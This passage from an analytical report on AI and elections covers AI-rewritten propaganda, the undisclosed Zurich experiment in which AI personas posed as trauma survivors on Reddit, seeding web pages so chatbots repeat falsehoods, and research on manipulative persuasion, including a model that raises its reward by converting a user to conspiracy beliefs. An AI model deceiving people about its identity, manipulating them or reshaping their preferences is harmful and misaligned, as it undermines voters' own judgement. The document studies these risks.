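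*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a real operation, DC Weekly, which posed as an American news site but had ties to Russia. In September 2023, the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from other outlets. It sometimes published its instructions to the model by mistake, which helped reveal that it was using AI. After the switch, its daily output more than doubled and it covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers also showed articles from both periods to 880 American adults, who found the AI-assisted ones no less persuasive.

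The study covers one site, whose operators chose when to adopt the model. They might have expanded that autumn anyway, perhaps with new money or staff, so the study doesn't show that AI caused all of the growth. The survey result is more reliable, though it measures how people responded to articles the researchers showed them. Publishing more articles doesn't in itself bring more readers. AI probably helped the site mainly by providing cheap, plausible filler among which to place a few false stories that mattered.

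### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested something closer to a persona network on people who hadn't agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters can award a mark called a delta to a comment that changes their mind, even partly.

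The experiment had three versions of the commenter. One used only the post. Another also used a second model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their Reddit history. A third was trained on comments that had won deltas. According to a draft the team circulated, the generic comments won deltas about 17% of the time, the personalised ones 18% and the specially trained ones 9%, against roughly 3% for human commenters. The draft also reported that no one in the forum had raised a suspicion that AI was writing the comments.

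Some of the accounts claimed identities that would give their arguments weight. One posed as a rape survivor and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. In their instructions, the researchers falsely told the model that users had given informed consent. The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a warning, and the team decided not to publish.

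The ethical problems also limit what anyone can learn from the result, because without a published paper, other researchers can't properly check the analysis. The design has weaknesses too. The researchers assigned the three AI versions at random but took the human figure from ordinary forum activity, where many comments are short, late or not meant to persuade. A fair test would have paid skilled people to answer the same posts. A delta is also an easy public courtesy, and the people who give it have come to the forum asking to be challenged, unlike Dana, who is scrolling past an argument about buses.

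The comparison between the AI versions is more trustworthy. Giving the AI the poster's details added only about one percentage point, and Hackenburg and colleagues found much the same in Britain.

### Planting material that chatbots repeat

An operator can also influence voters through somebody else's chatbot. One way is to publish a large amount of propaganda and hope that developers train a future model on it. This is slow, and the operator can't tell in advance what the developers will filter out. The other, quicker way is to plant pages where assistants that search the web will find them, since a page can affect an assistant's answers as soon as it turns up in a search.

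A single page can affect an assistant's answer more when few other pages cover the same subject. Suppose a fake local newspaper publishes a story that Reed fiddled his expenses. If five real outlets have covered Reed's expenses, the assistant can check the story against them. If none has, the fake story may be the only page that matches Dana's question. Researchers call such a gap a data void. A good assistant would say that it had found only one source, which was unfamiliar, but Dana's might just summarise the story.

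The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, seems built to be read by machines. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) point out in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that it duplicates articles across hundreds of domains, is awkward to read and has few human visitors. According to infoDOCKET's (2025) summary, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 and found that they repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. According to Lawfare, an earlier NewsGuard audit, in July 2024, found that chatbots repeated stories from another Russian operation, Storm-1516, in 31.75% of answers.

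Chatbots did better in a July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The testers took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread and wrote two questions about each, a neutral one along the lines of "did this happen?" and one that assumed the story was true. Six popular chatbots rejected the story about three-quarters of the time. They were also less likely than a page of ordinary search results to leave a falsehood completely unchallenged. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either.

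The three audits don't show a clear improvement over time, because they used different stories and scored the answers differently. All three also deliberately asked about falsehoods. Google objected that such questions are rare, which is generally true, but they may not be rare on the day a scandal breaks. NPR also counted an answer as a failure if it first presented the false story as true and corrected it later. Meta AI's answer about one story, for instance, included no doubts until the sixth paragraph.

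A chatbot can give a false answer without anyone having planted it. When the think tank Demos tested chatbots before Scotland's election in May 2026, over a third of their answers about the vote were inaccurate. Some chatbots made up candidates and financial scandals, with no sign that anyone had planted the claims.

### Candidates do it too

American campaigns are learning the same technique, usually with accurate material. *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), a New York Times report from July reprinted by The Straits Times, describes the case of Dustin Lloyd, who was seeking a Democratic nomination for Missouri's state legislature. When someone asked a chatbot whom to support, it recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, because of her focus on small businesses, which was also Lloyd's issue. He added questions and answers about himself to his website,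 and the chatbot then favoured him.

This comparison uses one question asked before and after a change, and chatbots can answer the same question differently on the same day. Still, a search-based assistant could easily respond this way, especially in a primary that few reporters cover. Caucus AI, a company that advises campaigns on chatbots, found that new text on Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes.

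Others propose to do much more than edit a website. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters story, describes a pitch from a firm called Visigent to Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger for governor of Massachusetts. Visigent offered to create hundreds of policy pages, buy space on sites that chatbots already cite, post on Reddit, and keep adjusting the material until the chatbots' answers matched his platform. Minogue's campaign didn't respond to Reuters, and the story doesn't establish whether the campaign accepted. Firms charge from a few hundred dollars a month for monitoring to tens of thousands for a full service.

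Lloyd published true information under his own name, which is ordinary campaigning. But a chatbot's answer may not show who wrote the pages it draws on, so readers can mistake a disguised source for an independent one. *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026), from the Society of Environmental Journalists, points to reporting that partisan sites posing as local news were shaping chatbots' answers about key races. Dewey Square Group, a public-affairs firm, found that far-right sites and sites with very poor factual records had made their pages easier for AI tools to read than more accurate outlets had.

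Planted web pages could matter most in obscure races like Okafor's. Voters in these races are more likely to want a chatbot's help, but few reliable pages exist, so a handful of planted ones might be enough to change its answers.

### The fake video about James Talarico

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a man in a video posted on X accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of sexual misconduct. The man claimed to be Talarico's former student. The accusation was false, and the video was probably made with AI. Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the video's audience at more than 850,000 in the first day, before X suspended the account. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a group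 that had spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024.

By the following morning, AI tools were repeating the false claim from X. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot chatbots both repeated it when NewsGuard asked about the accusation. Google's AI search summary did too, citing pages that didn't mention the accusation. Both companies had announced election safeguards a month earlier.

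On 21 October, the same day, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the real former student, Zyon Lewis, said he was not the man in the video. People were already voting, but until reports like that appeared, an assistant had little evidence to counter the accusation. This probably explains much of the difference from NPR's test, in which NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 stories. The same tools may handle a falsehood much worse when it is a day old than when it is a week old.

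It isn't clear that Storm-1516 intended any of this, and Brandt thinks the group may simply have benefited from it. A video made to spread on X would have left the same traces online whether or not its makers had chatbots in mind.

Chatbots seem unlikely to have given this claim a much broader audience than social media did, although Brandt also argues that they can do so. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate that chatbots receive 650,000 political prompts a week, or about 93,000 a day. If 1 in 100 of that day's prompts had concerned Talarico, about 900 people would have asked about him, roughly a thousandth of the video's audience. The real number could be several times higher, since he was in the news and estimates of political chatbot use vary widely, but it would still be far smaller than 850,000.

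Brandt's point about credibility is stronger. Someone who asks a chatbot whether Talarico has been accused of abuse has probably already heard the rumour and wants to check it, so a wrong answer misleads a voter who was being careful. In Zaller's terms, people received the message on X and the chatbot helped them accept it.

### Would a swarm of AI personas do better?

Schroeder and 21 colleagues, writing in *Science* in January 2026, expect operations to become much more capable. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions as they happen, need little human supervision, and can operate on several platforms.

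Schroeder and colleagues are mainly concerned about false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what those around them seem to think. If fifty accounts with different histories and writing styles all drift towards the same view, a reader may take them for fifty separate opinions. Schroeder and colleagues present this as a possibility that depends on how platforms rank and moderate posts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, also treats swarms as a plausible next step and suggests that a lack of training text in some languages may hold back fully automated operations.

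Parts of the forecast already exist in a commercial service that Anthropic exposed in 2025. The service had lasting personas, worked on two platforms and let a model choose each account's next action. It pushed moderate views through long, steady contact rather than viral posts, so the fact that none of its content went viral doesn't show whether it worked.

Total reach is also a poor measure of a swarm that concentrates on a small group. If 15 people regularly write about local politics on Dana's neighbourhood forum, an operation that adds ten fake neighbours would control 40% of the accounts discussing it there. The operation would score low on the Breakout Scale, yet it would make up a larger share of her political conversation than any advertisement could. No published field study seems to have tested whether this changes opinions.

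During the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content. Schroeder and colleagues think AI can remove some of the limits of a human workforce, such as cost and slow experimentation. But AI doesn't automatically solve the problem of finding an audience. Automated operations can also be poorly coordinated. A network of about 70 fake news sites that used Claude adjusted each article's tone for different regions, but revealed itself by publishing nearly identical stories about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another.

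The low engagement in the threat reports may not be typical, because a company can report only what it finds. A careful operation with a small, well-chosen audience is harder to notice than one that floods X with cartoons. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that operators may use different models at different stages. The Chinese strategy it describes favours open-weight models run on the operators' own machines, where the models' developers can't monitor their use. Some of the unsuccessful operations might have grown if the companies hadn't intervened.

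The reports are also biased in the other direction because Anthropic selects its most notable and novel cases, so the ordinary attempt may be even less impressive than those in the table. A campaign that reached millions of people would be hard to hide from journalists and platforms, whichever model wrote it. The Talarico video, for example, was traced within days. Small operations that work quietly are much easier to miss, and the threat reports can't rule them out.

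## Has AI-generated messaging changed a real election?

No published study shows that AI-generated messaging changed who won an election. But few studies could have shown it, because the shift needed to decide a close race is usually too small to detect. In the best-known cases, investigators have some evidence of how far the messages spread but almost none of how many votes they changed.

### What would count as evidence

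Suppose Okafor wins by 40 votes and Reed's supporters blame the bot. To test this, a researcher would need to know how many people talked with the bot and how their votes compared with those of similar people who never saw the link. Comparing the bot's users with everyone else wouldn't be enough, since people who already liked Okafor may have been the most likely to tap the link. Ideally, the group would have sent the link to a random half of the voters, but campaigns rarely give up half their audience for research.

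Ballots are secret, so researchers usually rely on what people say about their vote. Voters also hear from many sides at once. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), advertisers spent about $185 million on the Texas Senate race alone in the four weeks to 25 October 2026. Platforms own the records of who saw which post and seldom share them.

### How a decisive effect can go unnoticed

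Suppose AI messages raise a candidate's share of the vote by half a percentage point among the people who receive them. A simple comparison of people who do and don't receive the messages would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, if half would vote for the candidate anyway. This figure comes from the formula for turnout experiments, with 15.7 in place of the rounded 16. Hackenburg and colleagues' three British experiments on political persuasion had 42,357 participants in total.

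The calculation also assumes that everyone in one group gets the message. If only one in ten does, the average effect falls to 0.05 points and the required sample size rises a hundredfold, to 15.7 million people per group.

A shift of half a percentage point in vote share can decide an election. Donald Trump won Wisconsin in 2024 by less than 0.9 points. If one voter in 200 had switched from him to Kamala Harris, the margin would have moved by a full point and she would have won the state. An experiment with 50,000 people in each group would miss a half-point effect about two times in three.

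Researchers could avoid surveys by using official results, which many places publish by precinct. Suppose that precinct results typically differ by 3 points from what past elections would predict. A campaign that messaged every voter in randomly chosen precincts could detect a half-point effect with about 565 precincts in each group, which a party could manage in a large state. But if only one voter in 50 has a conversation, and the conversations move those voters by 2 points, the average effect in a precinct is 0.04 points. Detecting that would take about 88,000 precincts in each group, and the two groups together would include roughly every precinct in the United States.

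None of this makes a hidden half-point effect likely. The chatbots in Lin and colleagues' American study moved stated votes by about 2 points. To shift the whole electorate by half a point, a quarter of all voters would need to have such a conversation with a chatbot promoting the same side, and none of the effect could fade. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for any information about the 2026 election.

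### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Romania

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording spread on social media in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk with a journalist about buying votes. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. Progressive Slovakia lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, by 18.0% to 22.9%, and some commentators have since called the election the first to be swung by a deepfake (a realistic AI-made imitation of a real person).

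Nobody has established how many people heard the recording before they voted, or whether it changed anyone's choice. About 74,000 people, or one voter in 40, would have had to switch directly from one side to the other because of the recording for it to account for the whole gap.

The gap between the earlier polls and the result is poor evidence that the recording changed the Slovak election. Two exit polls wrongly put Progressive Slovakia ahead, and the recording can't explain that error because exit polls question people who have already voted. If Slovak polls could miss by several points for other reasons, so could the earlier ones. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, 2024) points out that Slovak politicians had long spread false stories to a public that already had little trust in institutions.

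The New Hampshire robocall is better documented. On 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, people received phone calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The state's attorney general estimated that there were 5,000 to 25,000 calls. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning them and said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

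Biden won about 64% of the vote as a write-in candidate, so the calls didn't change the winner, but they may have kept some people at home. Unlike most cases, this one could be tested, because voting records show who turned out. A researcher with the call list could compare turnout among the people on it with turnout among similar voters who received no call, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

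Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.9%. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, citing undeclared campaign funding and the opaque use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence".

Most of the evidence the government declassified had little to do with AI-generated messages. Intelligence agencies described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote, and influencers who took money to promote Georgescu. TikTok's recommendation system is a form of AI, but it selects videos rather than writing arguments. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, a rival of Georgescu's, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping him.

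The court ruled on whether the campaign had been fair and didn't estimate how many votes any of this had changed. In the rerun in May 2025, with Georgescu barred, another nationalist, George Simion, won 41% in the first round before losing the runoff. That suggests such a candidate would have had many supporters anyway, though some voters may have backed Simion out of anger at the annulment.

The contest for second place in the annulled vote was far closer. Elena Lasconi beat the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, by about 2,700 votes out of more than 9 million. Almost anything could have decided a margin that small, including a message whose effect was too weak for any study to detect.

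### What the reviews of 2024 counted

After a year of warnings about AI and elections, several groups counted the fakes. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined WIRED magazine's collection. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, searched for viral AI-made fakes in European elections. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, catalogued false claims about the US election.

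| Review | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | 78 election deepfakes from around the world | Half weren't meant to deceive, and the rest would have been cheap to make without AI |
| Alan Turing Institute | Viral AI fakes in the British, French and European Parliament elections | 27, of which 16 were British |
| News Literacy Project | About 1,000 false claims about the US election | About 6% involved generative AI |

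An Indonesian example shows why intent matters in these counts. According to NPR (2024), the party Golkar used AI to create a video of the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. Viewers presumably knew Suharto was dead. His son-in-law, whom Golkar also backed, won the presidency, but nobody can tell whether the video helped.

PolitiFact found that AI did not play an outsized role in American misinformation in 2024, when most people trying to deceive others still used staged or misrepresented pictures. According to VICE, the Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European elections.

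These reviews are good evidence that AI fakes were a small part of the false material in circulation, but much weaker evidence about votes, which none of them measured. They also counted public items such as videos, images and recordings. Fact-checkers can't see private conversations with chatbots, so the counts would have missed the kind of persuasion that works best in experiments.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay review research on persuasion and media use instead of counting cases. They argue that cheaper and better content won't have much effect while people give politics little attention and have firm views about it. Their argument also covers private conversations, but it is a prediction based on earlier research, not a measurement of what happened in any election.

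### The elections of 2025

Three days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake television bulletin showed Catherine Connolly announcing that she had withdrawn. It got nearly 30,000 views on Facebook in the hours before Meta removed it. Connolly won with 63% of the vote, and her lead was far larger than the video's recorded audience.

The Dutch election that month is harder to interpret. Two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's party, the PVV, ran a Facebook page that published AI-made images of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the Green–Labour alliance. Wilders apologised. Timmermans's alliance then fell from 25 seats to 20, but the PVV fell further, from 37 to 26, and finished about 0.3 percentage points behind the liberal party D66. If the images moved a few thousand votes in either direction, we couldn't tell from these results.

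The Dutch data protection authority had also tested chatbots as voting advisers before the election. The chatbots named one of two parties, the PVV or Timmermans's alliance, as the best match more than half the time, whatever views the tester had entered. Both parties lost seats in the election. The test did not measure how many voters asked chatbots for advice or followed it.

### The US midterms of 2026

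American campaigns used AI in advertising on a large scale for the first time in 2026. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was over 3,000 times the 2024 amount and that Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. The multiple is large because campaigns spent only about $50,000 in 2024. Total ad spending had passed $7 billion by late October, so AI-generated ads accounted for less than 3% of it.

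Republicans then lost races at every level. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. James Talarico, one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas despite a Russia-linked video that drew more than 850,000 views in a day. In the last month before the vote, ads supporting Talarico made up only about 30% of spending on the race.

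Tadepalli (2026) concludes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI persuasion doesn't seem to have moved voters. Tadepalli reasons that if AI ads had changed minds, the party that bought most of them should have beaten its polls, but the polls instead underestimated the other party, the Democrats, by about four points in key races.

This is reasonable evidence against a large effect but not against a small one. Suppose the ads improved the Republican margin by half a point. Without them, the polls would have underestimated Democrats by 4.5 points instead of 4, and nobody could have told the difference. Late polls would also include the effect of any ads people had already seen.

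The ads may even have lost Republicans some votes. One of Talarico's own ads said "Made by humans, not AI", and *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes Democrats trying to present AI ads as proof that Republicans couldn't be trusted. No one has measured whether that worked, and many viewers may not have known which ads were made with AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclosure.

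The midterms were a poor test of the chatbots in the experiments. AI made the pictures in these ads, but the ads couldn't converse with voters as the chatbots did. The campaigns that did use chatbots to argue with voters, such as the one in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race in April, had very few conversations relative to the number of votes.

Wrong answers about voting may have affected more people than AI persuasion did. According to Bode and Groome, Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that chatbots and Google's AI summaries correctly answered about 92–95% of questions on when, where and how to vote, and a smaller share in Spanish. If the 8% of adults who used chatbots for election information had each asked one such question, over a million would have received a wrong answer. Most would probably have discovered the error in time, but some may not have.

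### Is the lack of evidence reassuring?

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer in September 2026, Felix Simon accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon argues that it is harder to get people's attention and to change views they already hold, and expects these bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future.

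The Alan Turing Institute's final report on the 2024 elections, *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: Safeguarding Future Elections*, found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the US result, but attributed this mainly to a shortage of data on how voters had responded. The lack of evidence therefore does little to show that there was no effect.

*Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026) states that AI-driven persuasion "is already affecting electoral politics". That may be true of how campaigns work, but the experiments can't establish that it is true of election results. For example, 404 Media reports that Lin and colleagues' pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, four times the effect of video ads in earlier elections. That figure covers only the voters who had the most room to move towards Harris, and it measures the effect of a conversation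 on people who had agreed to have one. It doesn't measure how many voters would agree.

Simon's argument is stronger because it rests on direct measurements as well as missing evidence. The eight-week field experiment with a stealthy assistant, the response rates to campaign texts and Pew's 8% all point to low exposure. Together they make a large effect in any election so far very unlikely. They don't rule out an effect of a few hundred or a few thousand votes, and they only describe how people used chatbots up to 2026. If voters came to rely on assistants for political advice, Simon's first bottleneck would mostly disappear.

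Changed votes may also be the wrong measure of influence. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University say that Russian operations now try to change what people talk about and rarely try to change what they believe. They studied 11 invented stories of luxury purchases by Volodymyr Zelenskyy, which the Russian group Storm-1516 spread on X between 2023 and 2025.

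Their method gets around some of the attribution problem. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and the jeweller Cartier together before one of the stories appeared, so the researchers could count posts containing both words and attribute almost all of them to the story. On average, posts about each story made up about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy in the story's first week. This count would include posts mocking or debunking the story, and it doesn't measure how many people read them. It is still much firmer evidence of influence than exists for any of the election cases, though it concerns a foreign president's reputation and not a vote. The operation also paid influencers to spread the stories, so the evidence doesn't show what AI added.

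### Doubt about what is real

AI fakes could also affect elections by making people doubt genuine material. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argues in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that this is the main harm, because someone caught doing wrong can dismiss the proof as a deepfake. In August 2024, for instance, Trump claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Harris rally in Detroit. The crowd was real. Thousands of people were there, and many other cameras recorded it.

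Researchers call the benefit of making such a claim the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place before realistic AI video was common, so false denials of video evidence may work better now.

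Warnings about deepfakes can add to the problem. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, by John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022), found that telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve genuine political videos and no better at spotting fake ones. Voters have heard many warnings since. In a March 2026 Marist survey, reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. That is about ten times the share who used a chatbot to learn about the midterms.

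Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that people who see a public figure do something bad in an obviously synthetic ad may still feel worse about that person afterwards. If so, labeling an ad "made with AI" would not fully undo its effect.

There is less evidence that AI has made people distrust election results. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon regards a steady loss of trust in institutions as the more serious danger, and election officials surveyed by the political scientist Lia Merivaki share this worry. But in the United States, trust in results depends heavily on who won. In Pew's surveys, only about one in five Trump voters thought the 2020 election had been run well, compared with more than nine in ten after Trump won in 2024. AI fakes were far more common in 2024 than in 2020, so whatever distrust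 they caused was small compared with the effect of winning.

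## When does persuading voters take the decision away from them?

Persuasion takes a decision away from voters when their choice depends more on who got to talk to them than on reasons they would still accept after hearing the other side. One honest conversation with a partisan chatbot probably doesn't do this. Someone who controlled most of what voters heard about an election could do it, even with true statements.

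### When a vote is the voter's own

A voter has agency when her preference depends on her own reasons and she can revise it. Suppose Dana cares about the night bus and now prefers Okafor because Okafor voted to keep it. She would switch back to Reed if she learned that Okafor hadn't voted that way, or that the bus would bankrupt the council. The decision is then hers, even though a chatbot told her how Okafor voted.

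Dana doesn't have to work everything out alone. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a draft paper on the ethics of persuasive AI, points out that people depend on others for much of what they know, and that few could form all their opinions independently. Before the conversation, Dana couldn't base her vote on Reed's record on the bus because she didn't know it, so in that respect the bot gave her more agency.

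### Three accounts of manipulation

Manipulation is the usual name for influence that gets round a person's judgement, but philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that deliberately exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain that the hiding matters because people can't consent to influence they don't know about and may fail to resist it. If the Okafor bot posed as a neutral voter guide, it would be exploiting Dana's misplaced trust. A bot that made the same points but displayed Okafor's name would not meet this definition.

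Covertness is an imperfect test of manipulation, though. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that the most influential view ties manipulation to covertness, but warns against linking the two too closely. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert, which leaves room for exceptions. For example, an openly partisan bot could keep telling a lonely voter that she was letting her neighbours down until she promised her vote, even though she knew exactly what it was doing.

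Robert Noggle instead defines manipulation as influence that puts someone in a "faulty mental state", such as a false belief or an exaggerated fear. The lonely voter's guilt would qualify because it is out of proportion. But it can be hard to say which states are faulty. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) argues that emotion can be part of sound reasoning. Dana's fear of walking home at two in the morning, for example, is a good reason to care about a bus. If every appeal to feeling counted as manipulation, most campaign speeches would be manipulative.

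Philip Pettit's account of domination concerns power more than any particular message. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, without effective checks, even if they never use that power. The standard example is a slave whose master happens to be kind. Suppose one company's assistant answered most of a country's political questions, and the company could tilt the answers without anyone noticing. Voters would depend on the company's goodwill even while the answers stayed fair. The Okafor group has hardly any of this power, because Dana can close the chat and ask someone else.

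### Do manipulative messages work better?

El-Sayed and colleagues use these ideas to define rational persuasion and manipulation in AI-written text. Rational persuasion means giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation means misrepresenting information or exploiting biases and mental shortcuts in ways likely to weaken people's control over their decisions. They also distinguish process harm, which is damage to someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which is damage that follows from what the person then does. Process harm matters more in elections because people who disagree about politics also disagree about which votes are harmful.

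Rational persuasion can still lead someone to a bad decision if they lack an important fact. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who follows good advice to serve a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Dana would be in a similar position if nobody told her about the council's budget. The researchers list cherry-picking as a technique that can make AI persuasion harmful, so a bot that deliberately left out the budget might count as manipulative even if everything it wrote was true.

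Chatbots' persuasiveness may not come from manipulative techniques. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the studies on public policy, some participants discussed an issue with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. One version of the instruction told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while the other gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

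A second model flagged manipulative techniques in 30.3% of replies under the manipulative prompt and 8.8% under the goal-only prompt. Both prompts changed more minds than a set of one-sided information cards. The researchers found no reliable difference between the two prompts, though they could have missed a small one. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less persuasion and maligning other people with more, but this doesn't show that the techniques caused those differences.

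Still, this result suggests that training manipulative techniques out of models may not be enough to protect voters. A polite model with one-sided instructions may persuade people about as well as a manipulative one. Most of its replies would be largely unobjectionable on Noggle's account. They might count as manipulation on the hidden-influence account, because participants didn't know the model's goal, but only if the model also exploited a weakness.

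### Changing what voters want

The conversation about the bus changed Dana's choice of candidate by appealing to something she already wanted. Preference shaping instead changes what a voter wants. For example, a bot might persuade Dana that buses hardly matter compared with crime, an issue on which Okafor looks stronger. It is hard to tell whether this serves her, because the usual test is what she wants, and the bot has changed that.

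*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem mathematically. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories that would make him a believer. Bob currently rates the first exposure at −100, but once he believes, he rates each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them would reach −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. If it plans at least three steps ahead, its best strategy is to convert him.

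Bob's satisfaction afterwards therefore doesn't show that the change was legitimate. But relying only on his original wants could prevent him from ever learning anything. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count, and conclude that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One rule allows only influence that every possible version of the person would prefer to being left alone. In Bob's case, the system would have to do nothing. In an election, the rule could forbid much ordinary campaigning, because a committed Reed supporter may not want to become an Okafor supporter.

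Preference shaping can happen without anyone intending it. A developer who rewards a model for changing people's opinions also rewards it for changing what they want, whenever doing so shifts their opinions more.

The researchers measure a system's influence by comparing how someone's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed without it. Dana's priorities might change anyway during twelve days of news and family conversations, so only the difference counts as the bot's influence. A randomised experiment can estimate that difference on average, but it can't show whether the change was good for her.

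### The transfer argument

One argument against AI persuasion, the transfer argument, needs no definition of manipulation:

1. Take a voter with a particular set of values and reasons, shortly before an election.
2. If the chatbot's operator chooses to promote candidate A, she ends up nearer to A. If the operator chooses B, she ends up nearer to B.
3. The voter and the candidates are the same in both cases, so her final position depends partly on the operator's choice.
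4. If the operator reaches many voters, that one choice moves them all in the same direction.
5. Some control over the result has therefore passed from the voters to the operator.

In their Canadian experiment, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned the side each voter's chatbot took, and the two groups ended up about 10 points apart. A campaign or company using such a chatbot would choose the side deliberately.

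For one voter, the loss of control is small. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30, the assignment explains only about 3% of the variation between people:

share explained = (10 ÷ 2)² ÷ 30² = 25 ÷ 900 ≈ 0.03

Reaching many voters matters more, because the influence of many separate persuaders tends to cancel out. Suppose 10,000 voters each talk to a different neighbour, who moves them 5 points towards one candidate or the other at random. The average rating would typically shift by only about 0.05 points (5 divided by the square root of 10,000). If one operator's bot instead moved each voter 5 points towards the same candidate, the average would shift by 5 points, a hundred times as much.

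### Advertisements pass the same test

Every step of the argument also applies to ordinary advertising. If half of the voters see an ad for A and the other half see one for B, the two groups will end up slightly further apart, and a single buyer can reach millions of people. Newspaper endorsements work the same way. The argument shows that persuaders have influence, but not that the influence is wrong.

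It also doesn't show that voters reason badly. Suppose Dana starts out evenly divided between Okafor and Reed, and three true facts favour each candidate. Each fact raises her odds that its candidate is the better choice by a factor of 1.5. If she hears only the facts for Okafor, her odds for Okafor become 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is 77% confidence. If she hears only the facts for Reed, her confidence in Okafor is 23%. The operator's choice of facts makes a difference of 54 percentage points to her confidence, although every fact is true and she weighs each one properly. If she hears all six, her confidence returns to 50%.

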